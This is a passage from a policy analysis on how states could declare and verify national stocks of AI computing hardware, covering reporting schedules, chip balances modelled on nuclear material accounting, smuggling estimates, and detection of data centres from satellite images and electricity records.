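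The reporting burden depends on the threshold as much as on the cycle. With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the same country would have 3,234 sites and would process nearly 13,000 returns a year on a 90-day cycle. Large cloud companies could probably produce their returns from inventory software with little effort. A university department with 40 chips would have to find someone to prepare a return four times a year.

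States can get most of the benefit for less work by asking large sites to report more often than small ones. In the invented country, 34 sites have 20,000 H100-equivalents or more, and together they hold 70% of the total. If they reported every quarter and the other 100 sites once a year, officials would handle 236 returns a year, fewer than if every site reported twice a year. This looks like the best arrangement for a declaration that is meant to reassure rivals. The government would have to estimate growth at the smaller sites between their returns, and say so in the declaration.

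### Notices between reports

New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, combined twice-yearly data exchanges with notices of individual changes. The two governments compiled their data as of 1 March and 1 September and had 30 days to send it. The data included totals, figures for individual bases, and the identifiers of missiles and bombers. Between exchanges, each side told the other when a weapon moved to a different base or changed status, generally within five days. Some notices were due in advance, such as the 48 hours' notice required before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory.

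The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty in the twelve years before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, or about six a day. The system handled that volume even though the two governments had little trust in each other. Each side could update its copy of the other's data as the notices came in, so the half-yearly data exchange mostly confirmed what both already knew.

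Such notices matter even more for chips than they did for missiles. Nuclear arsenals changed slowly, so a figure from six months earlier was still nearly right. With compute doubling every 9 months, a figure leaves out 5% of the stock after only 20 days. Regular reports alone could hardly keep up unless states filed them every few weeks.

Notices need a minimum size, or nobody will read them. At the same rate of growth, the invented country adds about 160,000 H100-equivalents in a month. If a state had to give notice whenever a site grew by 10,000 or more, it would send at most 16 notices a month for new capacity. Other events would also deserve one:

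- the opening of a site above an agreed size, or its closure
- the sale or transfer of a large number of chips to another country
- the theft or unexplained loss of chips
- the transfer of a civil data centre to the armed forces

Advance notice of a new site reveals little secret information, because construction takes many months and is hard to hide. But advance notice of a chip delivery could invite theft or reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Notice within a few days of the chips' arrival would be easier to accept and would still come much sooner than the next report.

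When Russia suspended New START, it said it would still announce missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement covered them. Negotiators could likewise put the notices that matter most in a crisis, such as those about sudden transfers to the military, into a separate agreement, so that they might continue if the main one fails.

### Corrections

Honest states will make mistakes, especially in the first few rounds. Suppose officials find in May that two companies reported the same 30,000 chips in their returns for 31 March. If they just leave the duplicate out of the June total, rivals will see slower growth than there was, or may suspect that the state has hidden 30,000 chips. The state should instead correct the March figure, keep the original next to it and give the reason.

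An agreement could let states correct a figure without penalty until the next report is due, as long as no other state has questioned it. This would give officials a reason to look for their own errors. After that date, or once another state has questioned the figure, a correction would need supporting records. Otherwise a government could deliberately declare too little computing power and call it a clerical error only if another state noticed.

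Revised estimates need different treatment because they don't mean anyone made a mistake. When a site that missed the deadline replies, its real figure replaces the estimate. In the invented country, the 20 sites that hadn't replied might turn out to have 75,000 H100-equivalents instead of the estimated 60,000. The total would rise by less than 1%, and nobody should treat that as a violation. But if the late figures are always higher, other states will have good reason to ask how the ministry makes its estimates.

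## Checking the total against chip production and trade

A state can only have chips that it made, bought or already owned, and most chips appear in the records of a chipmaker, an exporter or a customs office. Other states can add up the chips in those records and compare the result with the declared total. This comparison, called a chip balance, reveals an omission only if the omission is large compared with the errors in the figures, so those errors determine how much a state could hide.

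### A worked balance

The balance needs two formulas:

predicted closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

unexplained difference = predicted closing stock − declared closing stock

The next table applies them to the invented country with 2 million H100-equivalents, which had 800,000 a year earlier. It gives a standard error for each term. The true value lies within one standard error of the figure about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. One column assumes that inspectors can see company and customs records, and the other assumes that they have only public estimates. All the numbers are invented.

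| Term | H100-equivalents | Standard error with records | Standard error with public estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 800,000 | 40,000 (5%) | 160,000 (20%) |
| Production | +100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 30,000 (30%) |
| Imports | +1,300,000 | 65,000 (5%) | 260,000 (20%) |
| Exports | −120,000 | 12,000 (10%) | 30,000 (25%) |
| Retirements | −40,000 | 20,000 (50%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| Predicted closing stock | 2,040,000 | | |
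| Declared closing stock | 2,000,000 | 40,000 (2%) | 40,000 (2%) |
| Unexplained difference | 40,000 | 90,000 | 310,000 |

The errors in the last row are smaller than the sum of the errors above them. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With records, in thousands:

√(40² + 10² + 65² + 12² + 20² + 40²) ≈ 90

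The unexplained difference of 40,000 is less than half of one standard error, so the country has nothing to explain.

Imports contribute most to the combined error. Halving the error on imports would reduce the combined error from 90,000 to 70,000, while knowing the retirements exactly would reduce it only to about 88,000. Inspectors with limited time should therefore start with the shipping records.

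The errors may not be independent. If one wrong conversion weight affects several lines, the errors in those lines can all shift the result in the same direction. In the worst case, the total error is the sum of the individual errors, 187,000.

### The test that nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA has used the same equation for decades and calls the unexplained difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the difference is rarely zero, because nobody can measure such material perfectly. Inspectors first estimate the standard error of the difference and raise an alarm only if the difference is well above it.

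If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors. A diversion of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, since random error is as likely to reduce the difference as to increase it. To have a 95% chance of detection, the diversion must be twice as large, or 3.29 standard errors. The invented country gives these results:

| | With records | With public estimates |
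|---|---|---|
| Combined standard error | 90,000 | 310,000 |
| Alarm threshold | 148,000 | 510,000 |
| Hidden stock with a 95% chance of detection | 296,000 | 1,020,000 |

Even with good records, the country could hide about 150,000 H100-equivalents, over 7% of its declared total, and have a 50% chance of passing the check. Running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in under five hours and 10^27 FLOP in about six and a half months. The balance is far too coarse to enforce the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, and only marginally useful for the two licensing plans. It is much better suited to an agreement that only aims to show rivals roughly how their computing power compares. With public estimates alone, though, a state could hide 500,000 H100-equivalents with the same chance of passing.

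Nuclear accounting has the same limit. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's benchmark for such plants is a standard error of 1%, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kilograms a year. A diversion would have to reach about 263 kilograms for accounting to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Inspectors at large plants therefore also use cameras and seals, and draw up balances more than once a year.

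Unexplained differences in nuclear material accounts have had very different causes. In 2003 Japan disclosed a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai plant, about 3% of what the plant had handled since 1977. Officials attributed much of it to plutonium lost in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the spent fuel had contained. Nobody found evidence of theft. At Britain's THORP plant, the discrepancy came from a broken pipe, which had leaked 83,000 litres of solution containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed room. Operators found the leak in April 2005, months after it had begun.

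Chips are easier to account for than plutonium solution because inspectors can count them. At a power reactor, where the nuclear material comes in whole fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the unexplained difference to be zero. A chip balance would approach that standard if every state declared chips by model and serial number. Until then, the errors come from missing records, estimated prices and unclear definitions.

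A state could also hide chips gradually. If it leaves 100,000 H100-equivalents out of its declarations each year, a single year's difference will usually stay below the threshold of 148,000. After three years the hidden stock is 300,000, but random errors of 90,000 a year add up to only about 156,000, which puts the threshold at 257,000. Inspectors who add up several years would therefore probably notice. Adding up years does not work if the same mistake recurs every year, because the error then grows as fast as the hidden stock. Growing trade also weakens the test, because if imports grow 2.5-fold in a year, a 5% error on them does too.

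### Few factories, few sets of books

Several steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculating, and dominates the packaging that joins it to memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. For a country with no chip factories, the production entry in the balance is zero, and nearly all its chip imports originate with a few suppliers.

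Inspectors can also compare suppliers' reports with one another. Suppose a chip designer reports 500,000 new chips with 144 GB of memory each, or 72 million GB, but the memory makers report selling it 86.4 million GB, enough for 600,000 chips. The designer may have stored the extra memory or ruined some of it in assembly, or it may have made 100,000 chips that it did not report. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check, which uses public data to compare the components implied by its sales estimates with outside estimates of supply. The check covers TSMC's advanced logic wafers, its packaging wafers and spending on high-bandwidth memory.

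Such checks have their own errors. Factories make chips on wafers, and some chips on each wafer are faulty. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, a factory gets 48 good ones when 80% work and 54 when 90% work. An inspector who knew the number of wafers but not the share of chips that work could be wrong about the number of good chips by an eighth.

A factory may also not know which company it is making chips for. Huawei obtained logic chips for its Ascend processors from TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the American rule of November 2026 also ended a self-certification route that let factories clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. Getting figures from TSMC would also be diplomatically difficult. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims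 and most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan's government probably could not sign the agreement, so negotiators would need another way to get the figures.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Nobody outside the companies has complete production records, so the best public substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using management's comments to investors, then divides each share by an estimated price. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates the price from production costs and profit margins. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of the number of chips.

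The assumed price has a large effect on a chip count estimated from revenue. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue through October 2025 to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. That is about 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

Company disclosures have since provided some tests of the method:

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
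|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025, excluding China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025, excluding China | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, through the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The Nvidia results are quite good for an outsider working from accounts and press reports. The Amazon estimate, which Epoch AI has since replaced, relied on satellite images of two data centres and assumptions about their share of the total. Its error was more than 700,000 H100-equivalents, at about 1.5 Trainium2s per H100. These misses are why the main lines of the invented country's public balance are assumed to have standard errors of 20% or more.

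Bookkeeping mistakes can matter as much as bad assumptions. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unnamed owners in its ownership data. This error had made its world total about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, too high.

The estimates also track sales rather than installation. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which may be on delivery to a company that assembles servers. Assembly, shipping and installation can then take months. If the stock doubles every nine months and the delay is three months, an honest declaration of running chips would be 21% below the sales figures. Unsold chips in a vendor's warehouse could have the opposite effect, because a state might declare them but the sales figures exclude them.

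### 20.2 million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how much capacity could be hidden. They put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

The figures of 1.12 million for China and 20.2 million for the world are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI's best estimates for Huawei alone are 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. These add up to 1.25 million, which exceeds the figure for China before counting any Nvidia chips there. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts China's share of the world's computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, close to the 5.5% that the two figures imply.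 The world figure is also close to Epoch AI's sales total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which is higher than the 15 million it gave when it launched the sales data.

The correction matters because Koopmanschap and Barten expect that owners can be found for much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If the unit is H100-equivalents, a million could mean 400,000 GB300s or 1.3 million Huawei 910Cs, and the two sets of chips would need very different buildings.

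The total is also out of date. If the world's stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Li measured, it reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter alone. Google held the most at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. No updated split between traced and untraced owners seems to be public.

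Ownership data do not show where chips are. Epoch AI has since added an estimate by location, based on customs records and domestic production. It places 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is nearly twice the ownership figure, which excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling to the ownership figure would bring China to almost 9%, so smuggling may explain much of the gap.

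### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of the AI compute in the country.

The first method starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for allegations that may be false, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggled chips have been detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80%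 plausible. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports gives about 700,000.

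Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Aqib Zakaria made the other for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
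| Epoch AI, missing chips | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, grey market | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, so a wrong assumption about the grey market would affect all three. The likeliest range is also wide, from a few hundred thousand to well over a million.

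Megaspeed also illustrates a chip balance for one company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips represents the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Some of those chips may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. Estimates of the company's purchases have since grown. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, gives $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025, while ChinaTalk reports at least $7.5 billion and says that American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation.

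If China left 300,000 smuggled chips out of both its declared imports and its closing stock, the omissions would cancel and the balance would show no unexplained difference. To catch this in a national balance, inspectors would need an import figure from someone other than the importing state. They could also add up every country's declaration and compare the sum with world production, but that would show only that chips were missing, not where they were. Errors in the data could also hide the shortfall. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, less than the 5% bookkeeping error Epoch corrected that April.

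### Chips made in China

Legal American exports to China should be the easiest part of a Chinese balance to check, because each sale needs a licence and the officials who issue the licences know how many chips they have approved. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that an American rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million H200-class chips into China, so outsiders without the licence records could be wrong by up to a million chips.

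China's own production is much harder to estimate. Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Analysts at Bernstein estimate 700,000. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents (with a range of 450,000 to 620,000). This range seems too narrow given how much the sources disagree, although the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Other Chinese makers contribute less computing power so far. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 chips in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's computing power.

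Outsiders can partly check Huawei's chip production by tracking memory, because Huawei cannot finish its chips without it. Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production and expects the company to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Huawei also uses stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes, so an upper limit based on the known output of memory factories would be too low by an unknown amount. The check will get weaker as Chinese factories make more of the memory, since their output would appear only in Chinese records.

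### Old, resold and retired chips

The opening stock in the first balance is the state's own claim. If a state hides 100,000 chips before its first declaration, they are missing from both the opening and the closing stock, and no later balance will reveal them. The remedy is to start the first balance several years back, when the stock was much smaller. If the stock doubles every nine months, today's stock is about 40 times what it was four years ago, so leaving out the old stock entirely would change today's total by only 2.5%.

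The number of chips a state can plausibly claim to have retired is also limited. Epoch AI assumes that most chips last between three and six years. At the same rate of growth, chips more than three years old make up at most about 6% of the stock, or 125,000 of the invented country's 2 million H100-equivalents. That is still close to the alarm threshold of 148,000, so a state could hide a useful number of chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped. Certified destruction, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would prevent most of this.

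Resale does not affect a national balance as long as the chips stay in the country, but resold chips can be exported without a clear record. For example, a cloud company might sell 50,000 old chips to a broker, who exports some of them in mixed lots of used equipment. The chipmaker's records would still show a sale to the cloud company, and the customs form might not list any AI chips.

### When exporters and importers disagree

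States could look for such losses by comparing what an exporter says it sent with what the importer says it received. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a version of this check. Each member state reports on individual plants and also files national totals within 90 days of the end of the year. For chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that can also be used as weapons or to make them, the state declares how much it produced, imported and exported, with the trade broken down by partner country. For a more dangerous group of chemicals, it also declares how much it processed and consumed. The treaty's secretariat can then compare the exporter's figures with the importer's.

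The exporting and importing governments' figures often disagree, usually for mundane reasons. One government may collect its figures from companies while the other uses customs forms, or only one may count a chemical in a dilute mixture. A cargo may also pass through a free port and never be recorded by the buyer's country. In 2008 the member states adopted common guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements between territories and exclude goods in transit, but disagreements continued. The secretariat asks both governments to explain a discrepancy only if it exceeds a minimum, which is 30 tonnes for the large-volume chemicals.

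Records of the chip trade would lead to many of the same disputes. If an American company sells 10,000 chips to a buyer with an office in Singapore and delivers them to a data centre in Malaysia, the US government could name either country as the destination. An agreement should settle such questions before the first declaration and require each state to list its chip trade by partner and by model.

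Ordinary customs statistics are a poor substitute for such a list. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American think tank AEI, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds. Its own production and its recorded chip imports, worth $40 billion in 2023, account for only about half of that. Many of the rest probably arrive inside servers, phones and cars, and customs officers record those products rather than the chips in them.

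China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the records do not prove it. Servers without AI chips, different customs codes or goods routed through Malaysia could account for some of the difference.

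C4ADS searched individual shipping records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

### What a mismatch proves

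If the unexplained difference is well above the alarm threshold, at least one figure in the balance is probably wrong, but the difference does not show which one or whether anyone lied. The state may have hidden chips, an exporter may have reported a sale twice, or the two governments may have used different dates for a shipment that sat in a warehouse. A small difference does not prove honesty either, since omissions on both sides of the balance can cancel out.

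If the declared stock is smaller than production and trade data imply, inspectors should look for hidden chips, unreported exports, or chips retired earlier than expected. If it is larger, the state may be exaggerating, or it may be honestly declaring chips that entered the country illegally.

China's published totals allow a rough test. The industry ministry's figure for the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's ownership data give 1.12 million for the same date without smuggled chips, so China appears to have declared 480,000 more than it could have obtained legally. Adding the central smuggling estimate raises the prediction to 1.78 million, with a range of about 1.4 million to 2.7 million, which includes the official figure. Chinese operators may be reporting smuggled chips to the ministry, or the ministry may be counting older chips or makers that Epoch AI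 leaves out. If operators reported sparse rates, the true figure is closer to 800,000, and China declared less than Epoch AI's estimate even without smuggled chips.

By the middle of 2026 the gap is reversed, with the ministry reporting about 2.2 million H100-equivalents against the 3.3 million implied by a 10% share of an estimated 33 million. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about a fifth of China's supply in November, cannot explain this gap, because the 10% share covers only chips located in China. Chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on could explain a large part of it. Unlike hidden chips, these would appear in the ministry's figures within a few quarters, so repeating the calculation in 2027 could help a rival tell which explanation is right.

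## Checking the total against satellite images and electricity use

Trade records can show roughly how many chips reached a country, but not where the chips are or whether they are running. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large data centres need outdoor equipment to get rid of it. Outsiders can count that equipment in satellite images, estimate the site's power from it, and convert the power into H100-equivalents.

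### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres. It learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier research, then studies satellite images and any permits it can find. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

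The estimate involves two power figures. IT power is what the servers and network need at full load, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI calculates them in turn:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × overhead factor

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies. By default, Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose data centres waste little power, and 1.4 for others.

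One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model uses these figures to estimate the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). An estimate based on the water flow stated in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, is almost exactly the same.

Analysts can estimate a data center's IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but the method is less reliable for some sites. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the type of cooling. Epoch AI's model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model can't estimate the power of Amazon's standard buildings, which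 have no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates, which ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Analysts can also estimate power capacity from floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which covers 403 very large American sites, found a strong correlation between the two. But floor area is probably a poorer guide for new AI buildings, which fit more power into the same space.

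### From power to chips

The conversion to computing power is:

H100-equivalents = facility power ÷ (overhead factor × watts per H100-equivalent)

The last term varies most. The next table gives values for it derived from four of Epoch AI's catalogue pages: *Huawei Horinger*, *Satellite Explorer*, *Google Omaha* and *Colossus 2*. Colossus 2 is the larger successor to Colossus 1, the cluster used as an example earlier.

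| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 2,100 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 1,230 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 1,190 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 440 |

Suppose a government knows that a foreign site has 100 MW of facility power but does not know which chips are inside. With inefficient chips and a high overhead factor, the site holds:

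100,000,000 W ÷ (1.4 × 2,100 W) ≈ 34,000 H100-equivalents

With the newer Nvidia chips of Colossus 2 and a low overhead factor, it holds:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1.2 × 850 W) ≈ 98,000 H100-equivalents

The high estimate is nearly three times the low one. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, the same site would hold about 189,000. If the 100 MW figure could itself be off by a factor of 1.4, the range for today's chips widens to between 24,000 and 137,000.

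Knowing the chip model removes most of this uncertainty. If the site has the same chips as Colossus 2, the estimate is between 84,000 and 98,000, depending only on the overhead factor. This is another reason to declare chips by model.

If the register is itemised, outsiders can also calculate how much power a site's declared chips should need and compare that with its cooling capacity. The port campus in the earlier example declares 70,000 H100s, which need about 86 MW of IT power at 1,230 watts each. If images show cooling for only 40 MW, most of those chips can't be running there, so the state has exaggerated or the chips are in storage. If images show cooling for 250 MW, the state may have left chips out, or the operator may have built space for chips that haven't arrived yet. Power estimates can expose some overstatement as well as hidden chips, especially if the register lists running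 and stored chips separately.

The factors used to convert electrical power into computing capacity need frequent updates. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity per watt at the record sites has therefore risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and an analyst using a year-old factor would underestimate a new site's capacity by roughly 30%.

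Upgrades at existing sites are harder to see. Epoch AI expects that by late 2028 Omaha's IT power will grow by two-thirds and its computing power 4.5-fold. Someone who watched only the cooling equipment would miss most of the growth in computing power.

### Telling when a site starts up

Satellite images taken over time can show when a building starts operating. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI judged that one building was running in June 2025, partly because its cooling fans left coloured streaks in the image. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan appears in several colours. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw water vapour above that building's towers but none above the towers of a neighbouring building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

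| Date of image | Buildings running | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | 1 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |

If China filed a quarterly register, a rival would expect the entry for this site to roughly double between March and June and again by September. The entries need not match this pattern exactly, because images come weeks or months apart and Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, assumes steady growth between them. A building may also start up before it is full of chips.

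Such images could help explain why the Chinese ministry's total for mid-2026 was about a million H100-equivalents below the figure implied by chip sales. If many chips were waiting for data centres to open, the images should show finished or nearly finished buildings whose fans are not turning. If nearly all suitable buildings were already running, that explanation would be less plausible.

### What Epoch AI's catalogue covers

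The catalogue has grown quickly. It launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed 96 sites later that month, and the catalogue now has 99, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power.

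The 45% figure is uncertain, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Coverage also differs greatly between countries. Globaia points out that only three of the 86 sites listed in September were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Permits are among Epoch AI's best sources in the United States, but many other governments don't publish them.

In its catalogue of data centres, Epoch AI prioritises large sites, though it accepts smaller ones abroad, and mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024. It warns that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A site's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

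A verification body would also have to use the same definition of a site as the states that file registers. Epoch AI groups buildings as one site if they have a common owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. A government could honestly list three such buildings separately, and an analyst who didn't notice the different definitions might report a mismatch at every one.

The method would also need to be repeatable, so that a state accused of hiding chips could check the accusation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies and keeps it private.

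### How small a site outsiders can find

Epoch AI usually starts with a tip about where to look. Finding an undeclared site without a tip is harder. The main public test of this is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

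This is encouraging for large sites, but it doesn't establish exactly where detection fails. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms, which matters when analysts search a whole country. If a program wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings produces about 1,000 false alarms. The invented country has only 34 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and analysts would have to pick them out from among those false alarms.

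Koopmanschap and Barten explain the result by what is visible from outside. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Why it stands out or blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
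| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | The whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore suspicious. The smallest sites use packaged air conditioners, which are also on 43% of all American commercial buildings, so spotting them doesn't help an analyst identify a data centre. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the same exteriors, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

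Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They stress that the figure rests on one open study. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that researchers don't know about. Governments considering an agreement should therefore ask their own agencies what size of site they can detect before adopting 10,000 as a limit.

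The limit will also change with the hardware, because a site's heat depends on how much electricity it uses, not on how many calculations it performs. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site with an overhead factor of 1.2 would hold about 19,000 H100-equivalents. Unless detection improves, more computing power will fit into buildings that outsiders struggle to recognise.

Identifying a site as a data centre also doesn't show whether it is used for AI. At Horinger, only two of the three zones have enough cooling to suggest AI work. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a model trained to identify AI data centres from features such as power, cooling, size and the density of equipment. Companies disclose few AI sites, so the training could not assume that every other site was an ordinary data centre. The paper therefore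 describes its method as screening for likely AI sites, not classifying each one with certainty.

### What electricity records add

Electricity records give evidence that doesn't depend on a building's appearance. A data centre's demand is high and fairly steady around the clock, while most offices and shops use much less power at night. A plain building with a constant load of 10 MW is therefore worth investigating. Because the records and the satellite images are independent, using both narrows the list of possible data centres more than using either alone.

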